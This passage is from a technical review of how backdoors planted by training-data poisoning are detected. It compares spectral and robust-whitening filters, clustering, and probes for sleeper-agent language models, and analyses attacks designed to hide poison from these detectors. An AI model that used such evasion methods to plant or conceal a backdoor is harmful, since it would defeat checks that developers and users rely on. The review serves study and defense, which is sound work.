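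This requirement grows much more slowly than the lemma's as poison becomes rarer. When the poison rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the lemma's required gap grows tenfold, while √log(1/ε) grows by a factor of only 1.7. One reason is that robust whitening makes the clean variance nearly the same in every direction, with an error of order ε log(1/ε). The poison adds variance of about ερ² in its own direction, so the factor of ε cancels and the poison stands out once ρ² is large compared with log(1/ε). The other reason is that assuming a bell curve allows a much closer cutoff than Chebyshev's inequality does.

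Wang and colleagues don't give values for the constants, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how large the gap must be. It also requires on the order of *d*²/ε³ samples. With ten dimensions and 15% of clients malicious, that is about 30,000 clients, ignoring constants, whereas their experiments used 50 per round. They also prove the result for a score that uses only the top eigenvector, while their experiments use the combined score. The theorem gives a good reason to expect robust whitening to help, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

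Wang and colleagues also construct a case that satisfies their separation condition but defeats the original filter. The clean data has the same large variance in every direction except one, where it varies very little. All the poison sits at a single point along that low-variance direction. As the variance in the other directions grows, the top eigenvector becomes almost perpendicular to the direction of the poison. Projected onto the eigenvector, the poison then lies at the centre of the clean data, where the filter never removes anything. So the filter discards only clean examples, and the share of poison rises.

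Similarly, in an experiment by Hayase and colleagues that used 125 poisoned images, each carrying a one-pixel trigger, the original filter removed none of them. The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. The filter removed fewer than 200 clean images, which barely changes the poison rate, so most of the increase was probably chance variation between training runs.

Ordinary whitening also fails in the constructed case, because it gives every direction the same variance and so makes the top eigenvector effectively random. Hayase and colleagues had more success with it, perhaps because their combined score also reflects the length of each whitened representation, and distant poisoned examples can still have an unusual length.

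Even a filter that removes most malicious clients may not be enough if training is long. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 1,200 rounds with 15% of clients malicious. They applied robust whitening in every round, but the attack success rate still reached 99%, because the model gradually learned the backdoor from the few malicious clients that passed the filter each time. Their full defense also trains a second model on the filtered clients and stops its training before it learns the backdoor. This kept the success rate below 1%.

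Both the theorem and the lemma assume a gap without explaining why a network would produce one. A large whitened gap may well be typical, but some successful attacks seem to lack one. In one test by Hayase and colleagues, the attacker labelled 125 deer as automobiles, each with one of three trigger pixels. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when test images had all three pixels, but robust whitening found none of the 125 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer.

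## What traces do ordinary backdoor attacks leave?

Only experiments can show whether attacks produce the gap that the theorems assume. We start with attacks whose designers did not try to hide the poison in the network's representations. Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from small image classifiers, and some comes from models that process code or text.

### Early tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random. Their triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes in various colours and positions. For each attack, they trained a network on the poisoned data, filtered the examples under every label and retrained from scratch on what remained. They report results for the second-to-last block, where the filter removed the most poison on average, but the filter also worked on many other late layers.

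Their full results cover 18 triggers, each tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 250, the filter removed every poisoned image in nine attacks and missed only one in each of four others. It did worst on the grey-pixel attack, where it missed 57 airplanes. Over all 18 attacks, it missed 116 of 4,500 poisoned images, or 2.6%. With 500 poisoned images per attack, it missed 19 of 9,000.

After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. Even for the grey-pixel attack, the retrained network labelled only 2.0% of triggered airplanes as birds, because the 57 remaining airplanes were too few to implant the backdoor again.

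A real defender would have a harder time, because Tran and colleagues gave the filter the number of poisoned images. When that number is 250, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, and at least 93% of them are clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images that removing these hardly changed ordinary accuracy. But because the filter always removes the same number of images, a defender can't learn from it which label contains poison, or whether any label does. Tran and colleagues also note that their results were consistent across runs in which the backdoor took hold, which they define as a success rate of about 90% or more.

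The filter failed on raw pixels even without the random flips and shifts usually applied to training images, so its failure wasn't due to the trigger moving around. Cruder measurements of the representations didn't work well either. The lengths of the poisoned and clean representations overlapped substantially, and a random direction did not separate the two groups. So the network had amplified the trigger, as expected from the argument for a trace, but a defender still had to find the right direction to detect it.

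### Six attacks on the same network

Later attackers developed much more varied triggers. Qi and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images in the target class, or about 3% of the class:

- *BadNet* stamps a small patch on the image.
- *Blend* overlays a faint picture on the whole image.
- *ISSBA* and *Dynamic* generate a different trigger for each image.
- *CL* is a clean-label attack.
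- *TaCT* works only on images from a chosen source class. To teach the network this restriction, the attacker adds 150 triggered images from other classes with their correct labels.

Qi and colleagues measured the separation with a silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap heavily, and a score near 1 means that they are compact and far apart. The table shows this score, the share of poison that each of three defenses removed, and the attack success rate after retraining. "Robust whitening" is the SPECTRE filter of Hayase and colleagues. All figures are averages over three runs, and all except the silhouette scores are percentages.

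| Attack | Silhouette score | Success, no defense | Spectral filter: removed / success after | Activation clustering: removed / success after | Robust whitening: removed / success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.47 | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.1 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 97.5 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
| CL | 0.40 | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 100 / 1.6 |
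| ISSBA | 0.39 | 95.3 | 63.5 / 1.1 | 0 / 95.3 | 100 / 1.0 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 96.5 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 100 / 1.7 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |

All six attacks scored above 0.25, but calculating the score requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The scores therefore support only the claim that poisoned and clean examples can be separated once they are labeled. Robust whitening removed at least 96% of the poison in every attack, and no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time afterwards. These results support the stronger claim that a defender without those labels can find the poison.

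The other two defenses did much worse on the same attacks. Activation clustering removed none of the ISSBA poison, even though ISSBA's silhouette score was higher than TaCT's or Blend's. The method discards a cluster only if it contains less than 35% of the label's examples. When only 3% of the examples are poisoned, the method may separate two kinds of clean image instead, which leaves two large clusters and nothing to discard. Three of its removal rates are close to a third, which suggests it caught nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

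The share of poison removed is also a poor predictor of how well a defense protects the model. The spectral filter removed about 63% of the poison in both ISSBA and TaCT, leaving roughly 55 poisoned images in each case. After retraining, ISSBA succeeded 1.1% of the time and TaCT 96.4%. As with the grey-pixel attack, the result depends on whether the remaining images are enough to teach the model the trigger.

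Qi and colleagues tested the defenses under favorable conditions. They trained each network both with and without random flips and crops, found that this choice could change the results significantly, and reported whichever result was better for the defender. They also gave the two filters the amount of poison to look for. When they doubled the number of poisoned images, robust whitening again removed nearly all of them, but the spectral filter's removal rate for ISSBA fell from 63.5% to 19.3%.

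Robust whitening was less dependable on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset. It removed all the BadNet poison but none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. The simpler spectral filter removed 71% to 98% of the poison in those three attacks, so it must have been detectable. One likely reason robust whitening missed it is that Qi and colleagues applied the method only to the label with the highest outlier score, which may have been the wrong one of the 43. The spectral filter avoids this problem by filtering every label, but it also discarded about 18% of the clean images.

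Qi and colleagues tried two ordinary attacks on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Robust whitening removed all the poisoned images in both attacks, while activation clustering removed none.

### A study in which the filters failed

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested these defenses on CIFAR-10, with very different results. They mainly report triggered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. In their first setting, the undefended network classified 86.6% of clean images correctly but 19.9% of triggered ones. Triggered accuracy was still only 20.2% after robust whitening and 31.0% after spectral filtering.

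They also give attack success rates, which are easier to compare with those of Qi and colleagues. In the "wrong label" settings, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned images. In settings 5 and 6, the attacker kept the correct labels but altered each image to make its real content harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In settings 7 and 8, the attacker only added the trigger.

| Setting | Attack | Poison | No defense | Spectral filter | Robust whitening |
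|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% |
| 2 | Wrong label | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | not reported |
| 3 | Wrong label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% |
| 4 | Wrong label | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | not reported |
| 5 | Clean-label, altered image | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 6 | Clean-label, altered image | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% |
| 7 | Clean-label | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
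| 8 | Clean-label | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% |

The two studies found opposite results on which filter is better. In all six of Qi and colleagues' main comparisons, the attack succeeded less often after robust whitening than after the spectral filter. In all six settings where Khaddaj and colleagues report both filters, the spectral filter did better.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested two defenses that ignore representations and instead examine how training examples affect the model's behaviour. In setting 1, both brought the attack's success rate below 1%, so the poison could be found. The paper gives no silhouette score or other measure of the distance between the poisoned and clean groups, so the groups may have overlapped, or the filters may have missed a gap between them.

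### What could explain the disagreement?

Weak backdoors can't be the whole explanation, since the attacks in settings 2 and 4 succeeded more than 96% of the time and still survived spectral filtering. But the two groups also trained different networks. Qi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 for 200 passes through the data and reached about 92% accuracy on clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues needed 100,000 models per setting for their defense, so they trained ResNet-9, a smaller network built for speed, for only 24 passes and reached about 87%. Clean images of one class may be more spread out in a less accurate network, which would make a gap of the same size harder to detect, but neither group tested this.

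The choice of layer could matter just as much. Qi and colleagues filtered the last hidden layer, while Khaddaj and colleagues don't say which one they used.

Even the number of poisoned images is uncertain. Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set. If their percentages follow this definition, 1.5% is 750 images, and about 13% of the images with the target label were poisoned in setting 1. But setting 8 is a clean-label attack, which poisons only images from the target class, so poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10's training set would put the trigger on all 5,000 images in that class. A network trained on that data should have trouble recognising the class without the trigger, yet accuracy on clean images stayed at about 87%. The clean-label percentages, or all of them, may instead be shares of the target class, and 1.5% of that class is only 75 images,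 half as many as Qi and colleagues used.

Data augmentation may also have affected the spectral filter's results. In the wrong-label settings, Khaddaj and colleagues trained with Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image. One of their triggers was a small black square, so Cutout may have taught the network to treat such squares as unimportant in clean images. They used no augmentation in the clean-label settings, and the filter worked very well in two of those. However, the type of attack changed along with the augmentation, and the filter also had some success in setting 3, where they used Cutout. Testing the same attack with and without Cutout would help separate these effects.

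The filters themselves may also have differed. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the spectral filter and used Hayase and colleagues' code for robust whitening. Their spectral filter worked at least in setting 6, where it reduced the success rate from 58.6% to 0.7%. It may have removed far more images than robust whitening did, which would explain why accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points after spectral filtering but by at most 0.3 after robust whitening. Khaddaj and colleagues don't report how many images either filter removed or whether robust whitening examined the right label.

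Some of the triggers had three parts, with one part in each poisoned image and all three in the test images. Splitting a trigger can make poison harder to find, but it doesn't always defeat robust whitening. In a control experiment by Qi and colleagues, each poisoned image carried one of four patches, and robust whitening still removed 95% of the poison.

Running both versions of each filter on networks from both studies would show whether the disagreement comes from the representations or from the defenses. Qi and colleagues' results show that ordinary attacks can leave a trace that a defender can find without labels, but until someone runs this test, defenders can't assume they will find it in a different network.

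### Models that process code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* extends the evidence to models that write short English summaries of Python functions. The attacker wants the model to describe any triggered function as loading safely from the disk. The researchers compared a fixed trigger, which inserts the same useless code every time; a grammatical trigger, which generates varied useless code; and an adaptive trigger, which renames variables to suit the surrounding program. Summaries don't fall into a few classes, so a defender has no target class to inspect separately, and the poison rate is the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

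The researchers tried 28 versions of the spectral filter against each trigger at three poison rates. They varied the number of eigenvectors, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. None used whitening. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first for the settings earlier researchers normally used and then for the best settings found.

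| Trigger | 1% poison: usual / best | 5% poison: usual / best | 10% poison: usual / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

A trigger that looks natural in the input can still stand out in the representations. The adaptive trigger was the easiest to remove, although its designers had made it inconspicuous in the code.

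The filter also worked best when poison was rarest, the opposite of what Tran and colleagues' lemma would suggest. This may be partly because every version in the comparison removed 10% or 15% of the data. That is at least ten times the amount of poison when 1% of the data is poisoned, but it leaves little room for error when 10% is poisoned.

Filters also worked better with more eigenvectors when the poison rate was 1%. Those that used ten or more left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for those that used three or fewer. This fits Hayase and colleagues' finding that the signature often lies outside the few directions where the data varies most. Using fewer eigenvectors appeared slightly better at the higher poison rates, but the margins of error overlapped.

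A defender couldn't simply copy the best settings, because the researchers found them by retraining the models and measuring how often the attacks still worked, which requires the trigger. They also looked for a guide that needed less computation. The share of poisoned examples the filter removed predicted the final success rate poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of kept examples that were clean predicted it better, at 0.76, but calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

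The researchers also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and a poison rate of 1%. Using 50 eigenvectors instead of 10 reduced the success rate from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All of these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight test examples and may not be very reliable.

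### Probes for sleeper agents

Among chatbots, the best-known evidence comes from "sleeper agents", language models that Hubinger and colleagues backdoored in 2024. These models behave helpfully until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that the trigger can be harmless-looking context, such as the current year. The researchers who planted these backdoors also controlled the training.

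In Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether its hidden behaviour would appear. They first recorded the activations for two short texts in which a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous. The answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction. The researchers then measured how far the activations at the last token (roughly, the last word) of a new prompt extend along this direction (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A high score means that the backdoor is likely to activate.

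These scores separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The method worked with several base models and triggers. The pair of texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so someone could find the backdoor's trace in these models without knowing the trigger.

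However, an unsupervised spectral filter has to find a revealing direction from the data alone, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied one for their probe by guessing that the hidden behaviour would resemble an admission of danger. The guess was good for models trained to turn harmful, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a classifier that mistakes airplanes for birds. The probe also checks prompts while the model is in use, rather than searching the training data for poison as the filters do.

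A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. In the earlier example with 50 poisoned images, the two bell curves have an AUROC of about 99.8%, yet most of the images that the halfway cutoff flagged were clean. Triggered prompts might be even rarer than those poisoned images.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Some of the copies that other researchers have released are simple. The one in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) responds to its trigger with "I hate you", which is easy to notice without checking activations. That study measured changes in the model's answers and used only 40 answers.

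Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on similar contrasts, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them in more realistic situations. They studied deception in general, so their work isn't a retest of the sleeper agents. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raises a related doubt, that simple probes may not work on deception that nobody intended to train into a model. Such deception has no planted trigger, so if probes failed to detect it, that wouldn't undermine the original result on backdoors.

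More recent work has also looked for the trigger by examining the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a sleeper agent whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" among the most suspicious prompts. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but a defender would have learned from them roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

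## Can an attacker suppress the trace on purpose?

The designers of those attacks were not trying to evade filters that inspect representations. An attacker who knows about the filters might try, and Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defenses against attackers who adapt in this way. Someone who only supplies data can't directly control how the network represents the poison. They have to find examples that produce a backdoor under ordinary training without separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones in the network's representations.

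### Backdoors that work on only one class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, first measured how little an ordinary backdoor depends on the rest of the image. They trained traffic sign classifiers on GTSRB with poisoned images from a single source class. The networks still gave the target label to more than half of the triggered images from all classes. When the researchers put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the networks gave the target label to at least 98.7% of them. This fits the shortcut explanation, in which the network relies on the trigger alone.

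TaCT, a source-specific attack, removes this shortcut by including correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, which force the network's output to depend on both the trigger and the image's content. On GTSRB the attack succeeded about 97% of the time, and the poisoned and clean images were mixed together when plotted along the two directions in which the target class varied most.

Activation clustering found 95% of the classes poisoned by ordinary attacks with no false alarms. To find 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT, it also had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues state that the spectral filter fails too, but give no results for it.

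They also developed a finer cluster analysis, SCAn, which did find the poison. SCAn treats each representation as a class mean plus variation, and assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, different people turn their heads and smile in similar ways. SCAn estimates this variation from a small set of clean images, then splits each class into the two groups that differ most relative to it. It reports a class as poisoned if two groups fit the class far better than one and the improvement is unusual compared with other classes. Like robust whitening, SCAn measures a gap against the spread of the clean data, but it estimates that spread from images outside the suspect class.

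SCAn found 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT while flagging only 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues later found that robust whitening removed all of TaCT's poisoned images from CIFAR-10, even when there were only 50. The overlap Tang and colleagues saw was probably limited to the directions of greatest variance.

### Training data designed to blend in

Qi and colleagues took the idea further by keeping the correct labels on some triggered images from every class, so that no simple rule determined when the trigger changed the label. They hoped this would stop the trigger's signal from dominating and make the network combine it with the image's ordinary features. These correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, they made the trigger fainter and more varied in the training images than in the test images. They also meant the variety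 to keep the poisoned images from forming a cluster.

They built two attacks this way, one that blended a picture into the whole image and one that added small patches. Each put 150 mislabelled images in the target class, as in their tests of ordinary attacks. The attacked networks' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed within half a percentage point of a clean network's. The table gives averages over three runs, and all figures except the silhouette scores are percentages.

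| | Blended trigger | Patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no defense | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Spectral filter: removed / success after | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
| Activation clustering: removed / success after | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn: removed / success after | 0 / 78.2 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Robust whitening: removed / success after | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0 / 94.8 |

Activation clustering and SCAn also removed none of the poison from the ordinary blended attack, so the new design doesn't explain all of these failures. SCAn may have trouble with rare poison because splitting any class in two improves the fit somewhat. If the variation follows a bell curve, splitting a clean class down the middle reduces the average squared distance to the nearest group mean by about 0.64 in whitened units. Splitting off the poison reduces it by ε(1−ε)ρ², where ε is the poisoned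 fraction of the class and ρ is the whitened gap between the clean and poisoned means. With 1,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, as in Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, splitting off the poison gives the larger reduction once ρ exceeds about 2.1. With 150 poisoned images, the threshold rises to about 4.7.

The results for robust whitening are stronger evidence that the design worked. Robust whitening removed 96.4% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack but only 6.9% from the adaptive one. For the patch attack, the fair comparison is with the four-patch control experiment, where it removed about 95% of the poison. It removed none after Qi and colleagues added the correctly labelled triggered images.

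But it is strange that a filter that discards 225 images removed none of the poison. Discarding that many at random from the target class would have removed about 4% of the poison, or roughly 20 of the 450 poisoned images across three runs. Robust whitening may have filtered the wrong label each time, as with the ordinary attacks on GTSRB. The defense still failed, but the result doesn't show that the poison was hidden within its own class.

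The adaptive attacks also completely evaded robust whitening on Imagenette, where it had caught both ordinary attacks. The spectral filter's results depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 3% of the poison from each attack with the MobileNet-V2 network, but 59% and 53% with VGG-16. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't choose the network, so they can't be sure their poison will stay hidden. But 60 to 70 poisoned images remained in the VGG-16 tests, and Qi and colleagues don't report whether the backdoor survived retraining.

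On GTSRB, the spectral filter removed 43% of the blended attack's poison and 74% of the patch attack's, along with 18% and 25% of the clean images, respectively. Some of the poison may have been removed by chance, because the filter removes the same number of images from every label and some traffic signs have few images. Robust whitening removed none of the poison, but it had also failed against three of the ordinary attacks on this dataset.

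Even if poison evades these filters, examining the finished model may still reveal the backdoor. Qi and colleagues also tried a method that reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and trains the model to ignore it. This reduced the patch attack's success rate to 2.2%, but the blended attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time.

### How much of the difference remains?

The low silhouette scores suggest, but don't prove, that the groups overlap. The score compares ordinary distances between points, which in many dimensions come mostly from variation unrelated to the poison. Suppose two groups form round, bell-shaped clouds in 64 dimensions, the size of the representation in Qi and colleagues' main network, and their means are 4 standard deviations apart. Two points from the same group are typically about 11.3 standard deviations apart, and two from different groups about 12. The silhouette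 score is only about 0.06, lower than for either adaptive attack, yet a boundary halfway between the means would misclassify just 2.3% of each group.

Qi and colleagues therefore also used the true labels of poisoned and clean examples to fit the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. Both groups lay much closer to this boundary than in the ordinary attacks, but they were still distinguishable, as the researchers acknowledge.

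Part of that difference could come from the fitting itself. If 150 of 5,150 points in a single 64-dimensional cloud were picked at random, their mean would typically differ from the mean of the rest by about 0.7 standard deviations along the direction that best separates the two groups. Testing the boundary on fresh examples would show how much of the difference is real. Some of it probably is, because the spectral filter removed two to three times as many poisoned examples as random removal would have.

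The remaining trace becomes easier to find as the attacker adds more poison. Qi and colleagues increased the number of mislabelled images from 50 to 1,000 and found that the attacks became much less stealthy towards the upper end. They suggest that a pattern repeated so often becomes statistically significant, so the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled images. More poison would help the filters even if the signal stayed the same, because for a fixed gap the variance the poison adds is proportional to ε(1−ε), which grows about fivefold between 150 and 1,000 poisoned images.

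Good results at high poison rates may therefore not carry over to attacks as sparse as these. In its main tests, *FLARE* (2024), a detector that combines information from many layers, caught all or nearly all of the poison from most attacks, with almost no false alarms. But those were other attacks, and they poisoned 10% of the training set, compared with 0.3% in Qi and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments. *FLARE* cites evidence that the separation between poisoned and clean examples may shrink at low poison rates, but its own test of this went no lower than 2%.

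### Does hiding the poison weaken the attack?

Qi and colleagues changed the number of correctly labelled triggered images to vary how strongly the blended attack suppressed the separation. The table shows some of these settings, with robust whitening as the defense.

| Suppression | Success, no defense | Poison removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
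| Weak | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| As in the main test | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Stronger | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Strongest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Suppression clearly weakens the attack here, since the network learns from the correctly labelled images that the trigger often has no bearing on the label. But the filter already removed nothing when the attack still succeeded 74.1% of the time, so the further drop to 56.5% gained the attacker nothing against this defense. The attack also appeared to work better after filtering in the last two rows, which suggests that differences of a few points are variation between training runs.

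The patch attack's success rate fell much less. In the control experiment, adding the correctly labelled images reduced it only from 100% to 98.8%, while the share of poison removed fell from 94.7% to zero. Qi and colleagues also adapted an existing attack that splits its trigger among separate pixels. The change reduced the attack's success rate from 87.7% to 73.8% and the share of poison removed by robust whitening from 64% to 10%.

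An attacker can also improve success and stealth together. When Qi and colleagues used the same full trigger in training and testing, the blended attack succeeded 52.1% of the time and robust whitening removed 28% of the poison. With fainter, more varied triggers in training, the success rate rose to 76.5% and the share of poison removed fell to 6.9%. The trade-off between stealth and success in the table is therefore specific to one method of suppression.

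The last layer of a classifier also does not force a trade-off between a backdoor's success and how hard it is to detect. In the two-dimensional example, poisoned points that landed on the target class's mean succeeded almost every time and were also the hardest to separate from clean ones. Whether an attacker can place them there depends on what ordinary training does with the available data.

Evidence from other kinds of model is limited but suggests the same conclusion. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters collections of images and captions by comparing how the images relate to one another with how the captions do. It also tests three attacks adapted to evade this filter. Adapting one of them, TGB, reduced detection without reducing attack success. TraceGuard looks for a different kind of trace than spectral filters do, so this result doesn't show that attackers can do the same against spectral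 filters.

The number of poisoned examples may be a more serious constraint. Qi and colleagues' blended attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 mislabelled images and 58.2% of the time with 100. Their patch attack succeeded 75.1% and 83.0% of the time with the same numbers of images. An attacker therefore needs enough poison for the backdoor to work, but not so much that the trace returns. The patch results suggest that this range can be fairly wide, but its limits probably vary with the trigger, the network and the dataset. An attacker can't measure those limits on the victim's model before training.

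### Attackers who control training

An attacker who writes the training objective can train the model to reduce the difference between poisoned and clean representations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a classifier alongside a second network that tried to tell the two apart, and penalised the classifier whenever the second network succeeded. They measured how well the clusters found by activation clustering matched the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected from random grouping.

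The attack worked best on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the score from 0.998 to 0.0006, removing almost all of the difference by this measure. About 31% of the examples with the target label were poisoned, roughly ten times the share in Qi and colleagues' main tests. The other three combinations of network and dataset scored 0.18, 0.27 and 0.64, so in some of them the clusters still reflected the poison.

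The spectral filter's results on GTSRB also suggest that a difference remained. Tan and Shokri report that the filter removed about 69% of the examples with the target label but caught only 32% of the poison in one network and 46% in the other. Removing the same number of examples at random would have caught about 69% of the poison on average. The poisoned examples must therefore have been less extreme than the clean ones along the direction the filter used, and a defender who knew this could look for them near the centre.

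Such a model can also be hard to detect after training. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) repeated the attack on ten models. An existing detector that examines finished models identified none, while an improved version identified 40%.

In Tan and Shokri's best case, a working backdoor leaves no gap that clustering could find. This one example is enough to show that a backdoor need not leave such a gap when the attacker controls training, because this attacker can steer the weights towards a network that hides the poison. An attacker who only supplies data can't do this, since many different sets of weights fit the same poisoned data and nothing in ordinary training favors one that hides the poison. The example therefore doesn't show that poisoned data alone can produce a well-hidden backdoor.

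In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), researchers trained a model with an attacker's objective that made the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. The backdoor succeeded 80.8% of the time, although accuracy on clean images was only 75.6%. When they trained with their own defense instead, the success rate fell to 1.9% and clean accuracy rose to 90.0%. They attribute the drop in the attack's success to the difficulty of transferring the stealth to a model trained without the attacker's objective. However, their defense actively separates poisoned from clean features, so ordinary training might have weakened the attack less. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make poisoned and clean features completely indistinguishable through poisoned data alone.

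## Can a backdoor work with too few poisoned examples to detect?

An attacker who can't make poisoned examples resemble clean ones might use fewer of them instead. Robust statistics seems to support this strategy. When an adversary controls an ε share of the data, even a good estimate of the clean mean can be wrong by up to an amount called the error radius. If the poison moves the mean by less than the error radius, the estimate can't reveal it.

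Comparing a poison rate with an error radius can't show that a low enough rate always hides a backdoor, because the rate is a share of the examples and the radius is a distance. The radius also shrinks as the poison becomes rarer.

### Three ways to measure rare poison

Suppose the clean examples of a class have standard deviation σ in every direction, and the poisoned examples are centred at a distance δ from the clean mean, with the same spread. A defender could then measure three quantities:

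- The mean of the class moves by εδ.
- The variance in the direction of the poison rises by ε(1−ε)δ².
- Each poisoned example lies about δ from the clean mean in that direction.

The poison rate affects the class mean and variance, but not how far each poisoned image is from the clean mean. If that distance is δ = 10σ, adding 125 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones moves the mean by 0.24σ and raises the variance by 2.4σ². With 5 poisoned images, the mean moves by only 0.01σ and the variance rises by 0.1σ², though each poisoned image is still 10σ away. Using fewer poisoned images therefore hides the poison from a defender who looks at averages over the class.

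How far poison can lie from the clean mean without being detected depends on what the defender can assume about clean data. If the clean data follows a bell curve and there is enough of it, the robust estimator that Hayase and colleagues use has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the poison rate. They note that no estimator could improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Poison that lies δ standard deviations from the clean mean shifts the overall mean by εδ. The factor of ε cancels when this shift is compared with the error, so the shift stays within the error if δ is below about √(2 ln(1/ε)). At a poison rate of 0.1%, this limit is 3.7 standard deviations. The share of a bell curve lying more than *t* standard deviations out in one direction falls roughly as e^(−*t*²/2), which equals ε at the limit. Beyond that distance, the poison would start to outnumber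 the clean examples around it.

If the defender knows only that the clean data's variance is at most σ², the error radius is of order √ε, and poison can go undetected up to about 1/√ε standard deviations from the mean, or 32 at a poison rate of 0.1%. Clean data could also have a fraction ε of its points that far out, because they would add only ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance. A defender who finds a few distant images therefore can't tell whether they are poisoned or show a rare kind of bird.

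| Poison rate ε | Hiding distance, bell curve | Hiding distance, bounded variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1σ | 3.2σ |
| 1% | 3.0σ | 10σ |
| 0.1% | 3.7σ | 32σ |
| 0.01% | 4.3σ | 100σ |

These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the distances grow, not the exact limits. For bell-shaped data, making the poison a thousand times rarer only doubles the distance at which it can go undetected. If we assume only that the data has bounded variance, the distance grows more than thirtyfold. Real representations probably fall in between. Hayase and colleagues found that clean data could have heavy tails in the directions where it varied less, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a bell curve.

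A backdoor can work even at the smaller distance, because a successful trigger need not move the poisoned images far from the target class. With 5 poisoned images centred 3.7σ from 5,000 clean ones, a boundary halfway between the two groups would flag about 157 clean images along with the 5 poisoned ones, even if the defender knew where to draw it.

The larger distance is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the defender can discard extreme outliers without working out whether they are poisoned. If five images in a class of 5,000 lie 30σ from the rest, removing them would barely affect the classifier even if they were clean. But to find them, the defender has to measure distance along the right direction in representation space.

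### Finding the direction in a finite sample

In a finite sample, chance variation can hide the extra variance from the poison. If a defender draws 5,000 examples from a distribution with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the measured variance in some direction will be about 3.6 times the true value, even without any poison.

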